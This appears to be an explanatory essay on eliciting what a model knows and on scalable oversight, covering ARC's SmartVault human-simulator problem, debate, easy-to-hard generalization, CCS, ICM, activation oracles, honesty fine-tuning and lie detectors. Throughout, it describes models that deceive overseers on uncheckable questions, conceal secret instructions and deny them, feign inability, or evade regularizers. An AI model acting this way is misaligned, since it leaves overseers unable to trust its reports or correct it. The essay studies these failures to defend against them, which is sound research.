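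Amplification also brings back the problem of the aided simulator, because S learns by imitating a person with helpers. Radhakrishnan suggests adding noise to the labels in the hope that S will learn "something more robust" than a simulation of Amp(H, W). Even with a stronger overseer, then, the proposal relies partly on how the model generalizes.

### A person who planned the tampering

Christiano and colleagues describe a way to obtain correct labels without analysing a plan afterwards. A trusted person operates the SmartVault and tries to fool other people who see only the video and the list of actions. The operator then supplies the labels, because someone who set out to tamper with the camera knows what the plan was meant to do, even if nobody watching can work it out.

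Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that the operator used any of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A simulator of the observer gives the same answer and is penalized because it contradicts the operator's label. The translator reports the tampering if the predictor has recognized it.

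If observers always considered three randomly chosen vulnerabilities, they would think of the right one in only 3% of staged attacks. The other 97% would be disagreement cases, so about 1,400 staged attacks would cancel the simulator's 9,000-bit head start.

The operator has to be honest, and tampering that people can devise has to be a useful guide to tampering that a stronger AI would devise. The operator may sometimes fool the predictor too, and then the correct label counts against the translator as well. To cover harder cases, Christiano and colleagues consider giving the operator AI assistants that teach people new science, so the operator can plan attacks no unaided person could understand. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants work as intended, but still find counterexamples in which a better-informed simulator matches every label.

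### Why supporters are reluctant to rely on generalization

Developers could skip this work if a model trained on easy questions reliably answered hard ones honestly. Christiano considered that possibility in 2021, but still believed that something like iterated amplification and imitative generalization was necessary to avoid the instrumental policy. (Imitative generalization searches for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions.) But he had come to think that a working combination of these ideas might resemble the naive strategy more than he had first expected.

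Leike objected to the "leap of faith" partly because a superhuman model would probably understand which questions people can't check. Those questions would be, in Leike's words, "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". A model that planned to deceive its developers could answer every checkable question honestly and lie about the rest, and its training record would be identical to an honest model's.

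Radhakrishnan's post discusses a test for this danger, in which one team produces copies of a model that try to undermine a training method and another team has to show that the method still works on them. A commenter on the post expected that no weak-to-strong method could pass such a test, but that some scalable oversight methods would. A method that generalizes from easy labels offers no defense against a model that behaves well only on easy questions, but a stronger overseer may catch the model misbehaving on some of the hard ones.

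Radhakrishnan's view was less one-sided. The post says the test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods, especially those that examine a model's internals, because the attacking team can alter those internals in ways that a real deceptive model might not be able to. Radhakrishnan couldn't see how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work on deceptive models, but didn't think this ruled them out. The post recommends treating oversight and generalization as a single research direction.

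Nobody has a good theory of how to design a training method so that it generalizes in a chosen way, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Researchers can, however, analyse the rules of debate mathematically before superhuman models exist. Google DeepMind is therefore more hopeful about improving the overseer's signal than about controlling generalization, although the paper also cites ARC's argument that better signals may not be enough.

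UK AISI made a similar choice in its 2025 agenda, which starts with using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. The aim is to prove that a training process with enough data, time and model capacity will reach a low error rate, ε. Even a low rate could be dangerous if a model could choose where to make its errors. Ordinary training may also push errors toward places that reviewers overlook. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

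Several of the people behind the UK agenda have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that mainly aims to find principled reasons for confidence in AI alignment. In 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its founders write that scalable oversight can provide a training signal as models approach superintelligence, but that it will run into obstacles unless researchers also understand what models are likely to learn from that signal.

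Practice is well behind these plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that supervising models whose actions people can't understand was still an unsolved problem. For much of 2025, Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear test of success, and had made little progress. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques couldn't help much.

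## The case for relying on the concept the model already has

Debates, critics and trusted operators require money and research time. They are worthwhile only if training on cheaper labels would produce the human simulator, and some researchers doubt that it would.

### Why truth might come first

Almost everything a language model predicts depends partly on facts. The result of a chemistry experiment, the output of a program and the score in a match report don't depend on who writes about them. Knowing what one group of labellers would believe helps a model predict only text by or about people like them. Pretraining should therefore give a model a simple concept of truth that it uses often, and later training should pick up that concept first. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) make this argument briefly in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they say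 that common training objectives can lead models to represent truth because it is useful for many tasks.

Simulating labellers looks like a more specialised skill than direct translation. Labellers get most questions right, so the simulator has to contain most of the facts, as well as a record of which ones these particular people get wrong. On this view, the simulator is the translator plus a list of exceptions, so it should take longer to specify.

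Christiano argued the opposite, because translating the model's terms into people's terms could take a lot of information. Optimists answer that for yes-or-no questions, the translation may only require reading one direction in the model's activations, like the linear boundary that Ravfogel and colleagues found. Answering honestly would then be simpler than almost any way of faking it. This is less clear for knowledge that nobody has put into words. A program that plays Go better than any person encodes a great deal of information about the board, but may not encode any of it as true sentences.

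The argument also supports using small sets of labels. At 6.6 bits for each predictable error, ten labels can move the odds toward the simulator by at most about 66 bits, even if every label is wrong. If training starts out favouring truth by a few hundred bits, it will still favour truth after those ten labels.

If all this is right, better overseers would mostly correct weak labels that were already good enough. In OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

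### Training on easy questions

If a few labels can point a model to truth, it shouldn't matter much whether they come from easy or hard questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions into easy and hard by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures.

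They then gave Llama-2-70b either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten answered examples in the prompt. In others, they used 160 examples to fit a linear classifier or fine-tune the model. Their measure compares these results with the accuracy of the same model given no examples:

Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

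Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

In the main experiments, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, and on the science questions they worked as well as hard ones. They worked less well when the jump in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Easy labels could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones were less reliable. With a linear classifier on the high-school and college questions, easy labels with a 10% error rate gave better results than hard labels with a 20% error rate.

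Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to answer from its representation of truthfulness, which should be the same for easy and hard questions. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was not just learning the format. Hase (2024) concluded in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, that the problem of scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought".

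But people knew the answers to all the hard questions, or nobody could have scored the tests. A model that gave the answers the exam writers would give gets the same marks as one that reports the truth. So the experiment shows that a few easy examples can draw out what a model knows about harder questions, but not which of the two concepts the examples led it to use. The model may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining, which Hase and colleagues could not check.

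Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them and divided each dataset into ten bins of increasing difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time. Training on easy bins helped mainly with bins of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below the model's level before fine-tuning.

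Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because they relied on human ratings of difficulty and used only two or three levels. Human ratings turned out to have little to do with which questions models get wrong. They may still be the relevant ratings for oversight, where the worry is about questions people can't answer. If most models get a question wrong, the model being trained may never have learned the answer, in which case no label can elicit it. Missing knowledge could explain why the benefit disappears, but not why accuracy falls below the starting point.

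The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights with plain supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hase and colleagues got their main result from examples in a prompt. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several ways of training on easy planning problems, and plain supervised fine-tuning was the only one that didn't help with harder problems. When the same procedures appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or even negative, so examples in one form may not pick out a concept in every form.

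### Consistency instead of labels

Unsupervised elicitation goes further and uses no outside labels. Its premise is that truth has a logical structure that few other concepts share. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Burns and colleagues turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in their 2022 paper. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It then records the model's activations for each version and subtracts the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally, it trains a linear probe p, which gives each version a probability of being true, to minimise the sum of two losses:

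Consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this loss alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss pushes one of the probabilities toward zero. Neither loss determines which side is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and took the better result, which amounts to one bit of outside information.

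On average, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. One model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when its prompt began with wrongly answered questions, but CCS was still 83.8% accurate on its activations. These results suggested that a probe could find something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

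But many other features are consistent too. Suppose h is any feature that is 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". A probe that sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a consistency loss of zero, because the probabilities add to 1, and a confidence loss of zero, because one of them is always 0. This is the first theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023).

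They then tested what CCS finds in practice. They took a set of film reviews and added a sentence to each saying that "Alice" thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so this was a strong distraction. Still, the model represented both features, and the CCS loss did not favor the review's sentiment over Alice's opinion.

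### Internal coherence maximization

A newer method asks for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each set of labels a score:

Score = α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

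The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can infer each label from the rest. For instance, if the labels mark honesty as less harmful than lying, the model can more easily predict a label that marks writing correct code as less harmful than cheating on a test of the code. The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to the penalty for contradictions. Without this penalty, the search could score highly by giving everything the same label.

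Nobody can try every possible set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones. It can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the permitted combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
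4. It keeps the change if the total score goes up. If the score goes down by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T). The "temperature" T falls over time, so the search accepts fewer and fewer bad moves.
5. Once the labels are in place, developers fine-tune the model on them as if people had written them.

Wen and colleagues ran this on Llama 3 models and compared the results with training on other labels:

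| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

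The blog task is the most relevant to weak overseers. Five annotators read the pairs of posts and got only 60% right on the test set, so a perfect simulator of the annotators would also have scored 60%. ICM reached about 80% without using any of their labels, which means it elicited a distinction from the model that people mostly couldn't see. But getting the truth instead of the annotators' guesses was fairly easy here, because guesses about bloggers are unlikely to be a prominent concept in a language model and nothing in the method pointed toward them.

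Common misconceptions are a harder test, because many people have written the wrong answers down. The 90.9% result on this task is less impressive than it looks, because the consistency rule used the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The rule required answers to the same question to share a predicted label if they shared a correct one. If the model could tell that one answer was false, the rule could therefore supply the right label for other answers it was unsure about. This leak may not account for the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse performance on this task when they dropped the consistency rule.

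They also replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random, and the models did worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, as concept pointing would predict.

To test whether the method works outside benchmarks, the researchers used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model on them. They then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with the company's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

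Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods produce most of the improvement. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own answers back as examples, and making them consistent, recovered 83–100%. Optimists can take this as good news, since a model that needs only random labels must already have most of what the task requires. But developers can't learn much from these datasets about how to choose between concepts, because the right concept was already the obvious one.

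Correct labels regained their advantage when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The correct labels then improved accuracy by around ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed. The researchers think that larger training runs teach the model something new as well as drawing out what it knows. They did not test ICM at that size, and had trouble reproducing it at all. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples.

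### A private liking for the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

Any language model can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, so the failure isn't due to a missing concept. Labels that always favour the sun poem wouldn't contradict each other, and the model could probably predict each one from the rest. The same is true of labels based on rhyme, length or ordinary literary quality. Nothing in the poems or the model shows which of these labels the sun-lover wants, so that information has to come from the person.

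Pointing without labels therefore selects whatever coherent concept is most salient to the model given the task description. When the description is "is this solution correct?", the most salient concept may well be the one the developers want. If it isn't, the method cannot detect the mismatch. In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods tended to follow the most salient feature even when the prompt specified another.

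A few labelled pairs would probably have been enough to convey the liking for the sun, and labelling them would not have required an expert in poetry. This fits the optimists' view that people need to supply only a little information. That information is harder to supply when the two candidates are truth and human belief, because the examples that distinguish them are the ones people label incorrectly.

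Wen and colleagues also keep a role for people. People would write the principles that an assistant should follow, and ICM would label which replies follow them. People would also have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, and Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight for this. Under this plan, stronger overseers would still have work to do, though less than if they supplied all the labels.

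### What people believe may be just as simple

One objection is that knowing what people believe is at least as useful to a model trained on human text as knowing what is true, because people write what they believe. On any topic where most writers are wrong, their beliefs predict the next word better than the truth does. Sturgeon and colleagues could read both truth and a historical figure's likely beliefs with linear probes, so simplicity alone doesn't favour truth. On questions that people can answer, a probe that seems to detect truth may detect only what a well-informed person would say.

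Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist beyond CCS. They think more sophisticated searches for a model's knowledge will still find its simulations of what others know.

Optimists reply that there should be only a few such candidates. A model benefits from tracking whether a statement is true and whether people in general would think so, but it gains little from tracking whether one particular person would agree, unless the text is about that person. Developers could therefore search for one feature that behaves like truth, then for another uncorrelated with it, and so on until they had found them all. Even if there were 1,024, ten bits of information would be enough to identify the right one, compared with the 9,000 bits in Christiano's example.

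Those ten bits might not require a stronger overseer. On a question that the model can answer but no human can, the feature for human belief should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%. To tell the two features apart, developers need to know only that people can't answer the question, not what the answer is.

This test would not work on the tampered SmartVault. The viewer there is confident but wrong, so both features would give confident answers. Developers would have to tell the features apart on other questions, where people are aware that they don't know the answer, and then apply the right feature to the vault. That works only if the same feature represents the model's own belief in both cases.

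Some candidate features may also pass the test without representing what the model believes. A model that has read a lot about AI may represent what a deceptive AI system would answer, and that feature would also give confident answers to questions beyond human knowledge. To rule it out, developers would need some further difference between a model's belief and a simulated lie. One suggestion is that lying takes extra work, because a simulated liar has to keep track of when it departs from the truth. Its lies should therefore be easier to predict from its own internal states than from the internal states behind an honest answer.

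## The case that neither labels nor better labellers are enough

Supporters of stronger overseers borrow the human simulator from ARC's report, but ARC did not conclude that stronger overseers would solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and imitative generalization had overcome every other difficulty, and still believed that training could produce a reporter that says the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it.

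ARC sets a demanding standard for training strategies. It treats research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. That world may be unlikely, but the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, when the predictor has worked out the right one. The strategy must also need only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it, so that nobody has an economic reason to skip it. ARC chose this standard because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

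### Three ways to get better labels

Suppose a trusted operator stages attacks on the camera and labels the results. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, because that observer thinks of only a few of the camera's 100 vulnerabilities. But training could instead produce a reporter that checks for all 100. If the operator used number 9, for example, this reporter would notice and give the same answer as the operator. It would go wrong only if the predictor had missed the trick, and then the direct translator would be wrong too, so no staged attack favours the direct translator over this reporter. When the strong AI later exploits a quirk of transistor physics that no human knows about, the reporter finds none of the 100 vulnerabilities in use and answers that the diamond is safe.

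AI assistants could teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this might take too many resources. Gradient descent and science are different ways of acquiring knowledge, and for some knowledge gradient descent may need far fewer resources. For example, a future version of AlphaFold might predict a protein's shape with far fewer resources than it would take to train a model to explain why the protein folds that way. With limited resources, the assistants could then teach people only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that uses the best understanding people can reach with those resources would match every label, but would miss any tampering that depends on what people weren't taught. The counterexample would fail if someone showed that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

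Imitative generalization is meant to close this gap by having people adopt the best world model that gradient descent can find. But this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". ARC compares this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe and a program that turns it into video. People could predict every video but would still have to find the diamond in the code. Christiano and colleagues think the right match between code and everyday objects might be obvious once someone found it, but they have no general procedure for recognizing it. An ordinary search for a match might produce a human simulator again.

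### The simulator of the stronger overseer

In the earlier calculation, about 1,360 correct labels on disagreement cases cancelled the 9,000-bit head start of a reporter that simulates an unaided person. Those labels don't favour the translator over a reporter that simulates the aided person who wrote them, because that reporter predicts each label equally well.

Under Christiano's made-up figures, the unaided simulator takes 1,000 bits to specify and the translator 10,000. Suppose it takes another 3,000 bits to describe the tools and knowledge of the aided person. After n correct labels, the odds for the aided simulator against the translator are

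log₂(odds) = 10,000 − 4,000 + n × log₂(0.99/0.99) = 6,000

for every n, so no number of correct labels removes the aided simulator's lead.

Better overseers may still help indirectly, because a more sophisticated overseer is harder to simulate. If the simulator of an aided overseer took more than 10,000 bits, the translator would be simpler and would start with an advantage. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this possibility following ARC's early 2022 contest for solutions to the problem. ARC uses "human simulator" to mean a model of the whole process in which AI helps people to train better AI, which helps them again, and so on. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or it might be right about everything. ARC replies that somebody would have to give a reason to expect either outcome, and that nobody had.

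### Extrapolating to a better evaluator

Several contestants proposed training on a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N), hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might learn to simulate some later overseer H(M), who is better than any overseer in the training data but can still miss tampering. Developers could mark each label with the number of the overseer who gave it. The model would then probably learn how labels depend on that number, but nobody knows how it would respond to a number that no real overseer could have.

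Harris and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers written from four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label that named the slant. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which never appeared in training. The model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training on the same answers without labels. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

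In another experiment, a model had to say whether a user's sum was correct, and the reward often favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time instead of 47.9%. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

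These models extrapolated beyond the evaluators they had trained with, which ARC's argument does not guarantee. But people already understand what an "unbiased" or "not suggestible" evaluator is, and anyone can check a one-digit sum, whereas ARC is worried about an evaluator who knows things that no human does.

### Five penalties on the simulator

A regularizer might separate the two reporters if labels can't. Christiano and colleagues consider five features of how the human simulator works that training could penalize.

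Penalizing complexity, the simplest idea, can favour the simulator, as the Game of Life example showed. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, doesn't remove the problem, because translating even one concept can take more information than describing how people think.

Developers could penalize computation time instead. To answer a single question, the simulator must reason through a human's view of the whole scene, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But a lookup may be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, and the human reasoning may be easy in the cases that appear in training. Harder cases help only if the translator can solve them and the simulator can't. Neither could decode an encrypted message, for example. ARC found the counterexample of slow lookups and easy human reasoning less decisive than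 the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage.

Developers could also penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage, because a viewer's belief depends on whether the screen rips. The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will actually be safe is still unsettled. A reporter that answers as soon as either the viewers' belief or the diamond's fate is settled therefore finishes earlier than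 the translator, and reports that the diamond is safe.

The fourth penalty is for working with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. This takes little extra information if the predictor has a short description, as it would if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

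The last idea is to compare answers across many inputs. Suppose the SmartVault's actions include a harmless-looking pattern, such as reading one memory location again and again. The predictor knows that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time and that the diamond has a 1% chance of really being safe. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. People don't know what the pattern does and consider tampering and real safety equally unlikely. The two reporters then give these answers on average:

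| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost exclude each other. This correlation comes only from how people explain a video, since either fact is enough to explain it, and nothing in the vault produces it. A regularizer could penalize such correlations.

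A more elaborate simulator could detect correlations that would expose it and adjust its answers to remove them. This requires identifying where people's predictions go wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human model might be enough for that. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, this still takes far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think there may be a consistency check that would make honesty take less computation than simulation.

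### The reporter that answers at random

The contest drew 197 proposals, and 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal only had to get past the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so ARC could award a prize to an idea and also publish a new counterexample to it.

A common proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, but a reporter can do this without reporting what happened in the vault. The proposal started from two vaults with identical footage, only one of which contains the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different ones. However, a reporter can also vary its answers by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities that a viewer would consider consistent with the footage. If a viewer would put the chance of tampering at 5%, the reporter answers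 "tampering" for about 5% of internal states, regardless of what happened in the vault.

Other contestants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state, since random answers would be hard for it to use. But the reporter could pass on information about that state through its choice of words. If developers allowed only short answers and checked them for consistency, the reporter could still encode the information in details that the footage leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

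One proposal resembled the optimistic view that a model honest early in training will stay honest. Developers would start with a predictor so simple that translating is easier than simulating people, then update the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. Each step should require less change than switching to simulation. Alignment Research Center (ARC) staff replied that a predictor may acquire a second, quite different way of modelling the world, like someone who has followed every cell in the Game of Life and then starts to think in terms of moving objects. The reporter would suddenly have to learn an entirely new translation, and simulating people might be simpler for whatever the predictor models in the new way. ARC expects the resulting reporter to be honest about some of what the predictor knows but not the rest.

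### Why a probe inherits the ambiguity

If researchers can't trust a reporter, they could try to read the model's knowledge from its activations. That helps only if they know what to look for, and a probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter.

Suppose the activations contain two features, t for whether a claim is true and b for whether people would believe it, each equal to 1 or 0. A linear probe can mix them:

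p = αt + (1 − α)b

On every correctly labelled example, t equals b, so p matches the label whatever α is. For the claim that the diamond in the tampered vault is safe, t is 0 and b is 1, so p is 1 − α, which the labels don't determine.

A common regularizer, which penalizes large weights, does determine α. If the two features are perpendicular and the model represents belief twice as strongly as truth, the smallest weights that fit the labels give α = 1/5, and the probe assigns the claim a probability of 80%. If truth is instead represented twice as strongly as belief, that probability is 20%. The result therefore depends on which concept is more salient, as it did for the methods that use no labels.

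Christiano and colleagues considered the simple case in which one neuron represents the diamond. Researchers might find a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" by mistake, but could perhaps rule it out by looking at how it connects to other neurons. The problem is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the whole network. With enough freedom to choose the function, researchers could construct the concept they were looking for instead of finding it.

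### Activation oracles

Newer methods train a language model to interpret activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one model's activations into the prompt of another, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. They trained these oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chatbot has received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including "Is this statement true?" In the rest, it predicts the words that came before or after the activations, so the text supplies the right answer and nobody has to label anything.

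The oracles could find information that a model withheld. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 models trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. For models that follow an encoded instruction and conceal it, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that doesn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

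An outside observer couldn't guess the secret word from the conversation, so these tests go beyond easy questions. But they don't separate truth from human belief, because the models had no reason to represent a false human belief about the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the SmartVault, this would mean reconstructing the footage and describing what it shows, which is how the human simulator goes wrong. Oracles may also have blind spots for specific concepts, as described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which compares oracles trained on an ordinary model with oracles trained on models that keep a secret word.

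### Honesty fine-tuning

Making the model itself more honest may be easier. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways of doing this on five groups of questions that Claude models often answered dishonestly. They allowed no labels from the test tasks because, they argued, honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. Their best method fine-tuned each model on unrelated conversations in which an assistant admits to deceptive instructions or to an earlier lie.

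Honest answers rose from 27% to 52% on average, and to 65% when the prompt also asked for honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary text or code clearly had less effect, so the increase was not just due to the models losing their ability to lie. Steering the models' activations toward honesty helped less.

In one of the five tests, a disagreement case, the model follows an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies having received one. An overseer who can't read the cipher would believe the denial, but the model must understand the instruction to follow it. With the best combination of training and prompting, honesty on this test reached roughly 80%, although no example showed the model how to answer questions about ciphers. A simulator of the uninformed overseer would have kept denying the instruction. This is some evidence that honesty can generalize past what an overseer knows, at least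 when the model can state the hidden fact in a few plain words. On a model with a hidden goal, fine-tuning raised honesty only to 36%.

### Lie detectors

Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own answers were false. The models did this fairly well without training, scoring 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Honesty fine-tuning and prompting raised the average to 0.88. Linear probes for truth did so badly in early tests that the researchers dropped them.

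Training a detector directly on examples of lies was less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including ones where models changed an answer to please the user or pretended to be bad at chess. They counted a false statement as a lie if the model had given a different answer when asked neutrally, and used GPT-5 to check the labels. They then fine-tuned Gemma models on half of the types of lie. Scores on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but scores on the others were 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the models without fine-tuning.

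Here too, a detector could fit the training labels by learning either what lies have in common or what each setting looks like. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play, which suggests that the detectors learned the settings. But the labels were also unreliable. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and a model playing a company spokesperson may not have been lying in any useful sense. Larger models did much better without training. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a conversation contained a lie.

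Developers could use a detector to decide which answers to check more closely. Chris Cundy, in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, described an experiment with 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. The detector used the model's activations. If it flagged a reply, the pair went to an expensive labeller who could recognize deception and preferred the truthful reply. Otherwise the pair went to a cheap labeller who preferred the deceptive one, as people might when they can't tell that a model has exaggerated its success. Training on these preferences produced an overwhelmingly honest model if the detector caught most deception, but if it missed too much, over 80% of the model's replies were deceptive.

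The detector in this scheme doesn't replace the stronger overseer, because it learns from a small set of reliable labels and somebody has to judge the replies it flags. The detector may also have learned partly the wrong thing. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the paper behind the talk, examines one example closely and finds that the detector mostly tracks whether a reply is true but also relies on spurious correlations.

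### How much weight the worst case deserves

ARC gives no probability for any of its counterexamples. Some require a predictor that is vastly larger than any human's model of the world, or one that has no concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI will describe the world in entirely new physics, and worry more about a messy mismatch that is hard to put into words. A developer with a limited budget might therefore reasonably ask why these cases should affect what it spends.

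This reply is strongest when the model is only moderately ahead of its overseer, because few questions will fool the overseer. Suppose 10% of plans fool an unaided person and 0.1% fool a person with good tools. The tools then remove 99% of the simulator's errors, even though they never produce a translator. ARC describes a hope of this kind, in which debate and similar methods keep weaker AI systems safe long enough for those systems to help find a lasting solution.

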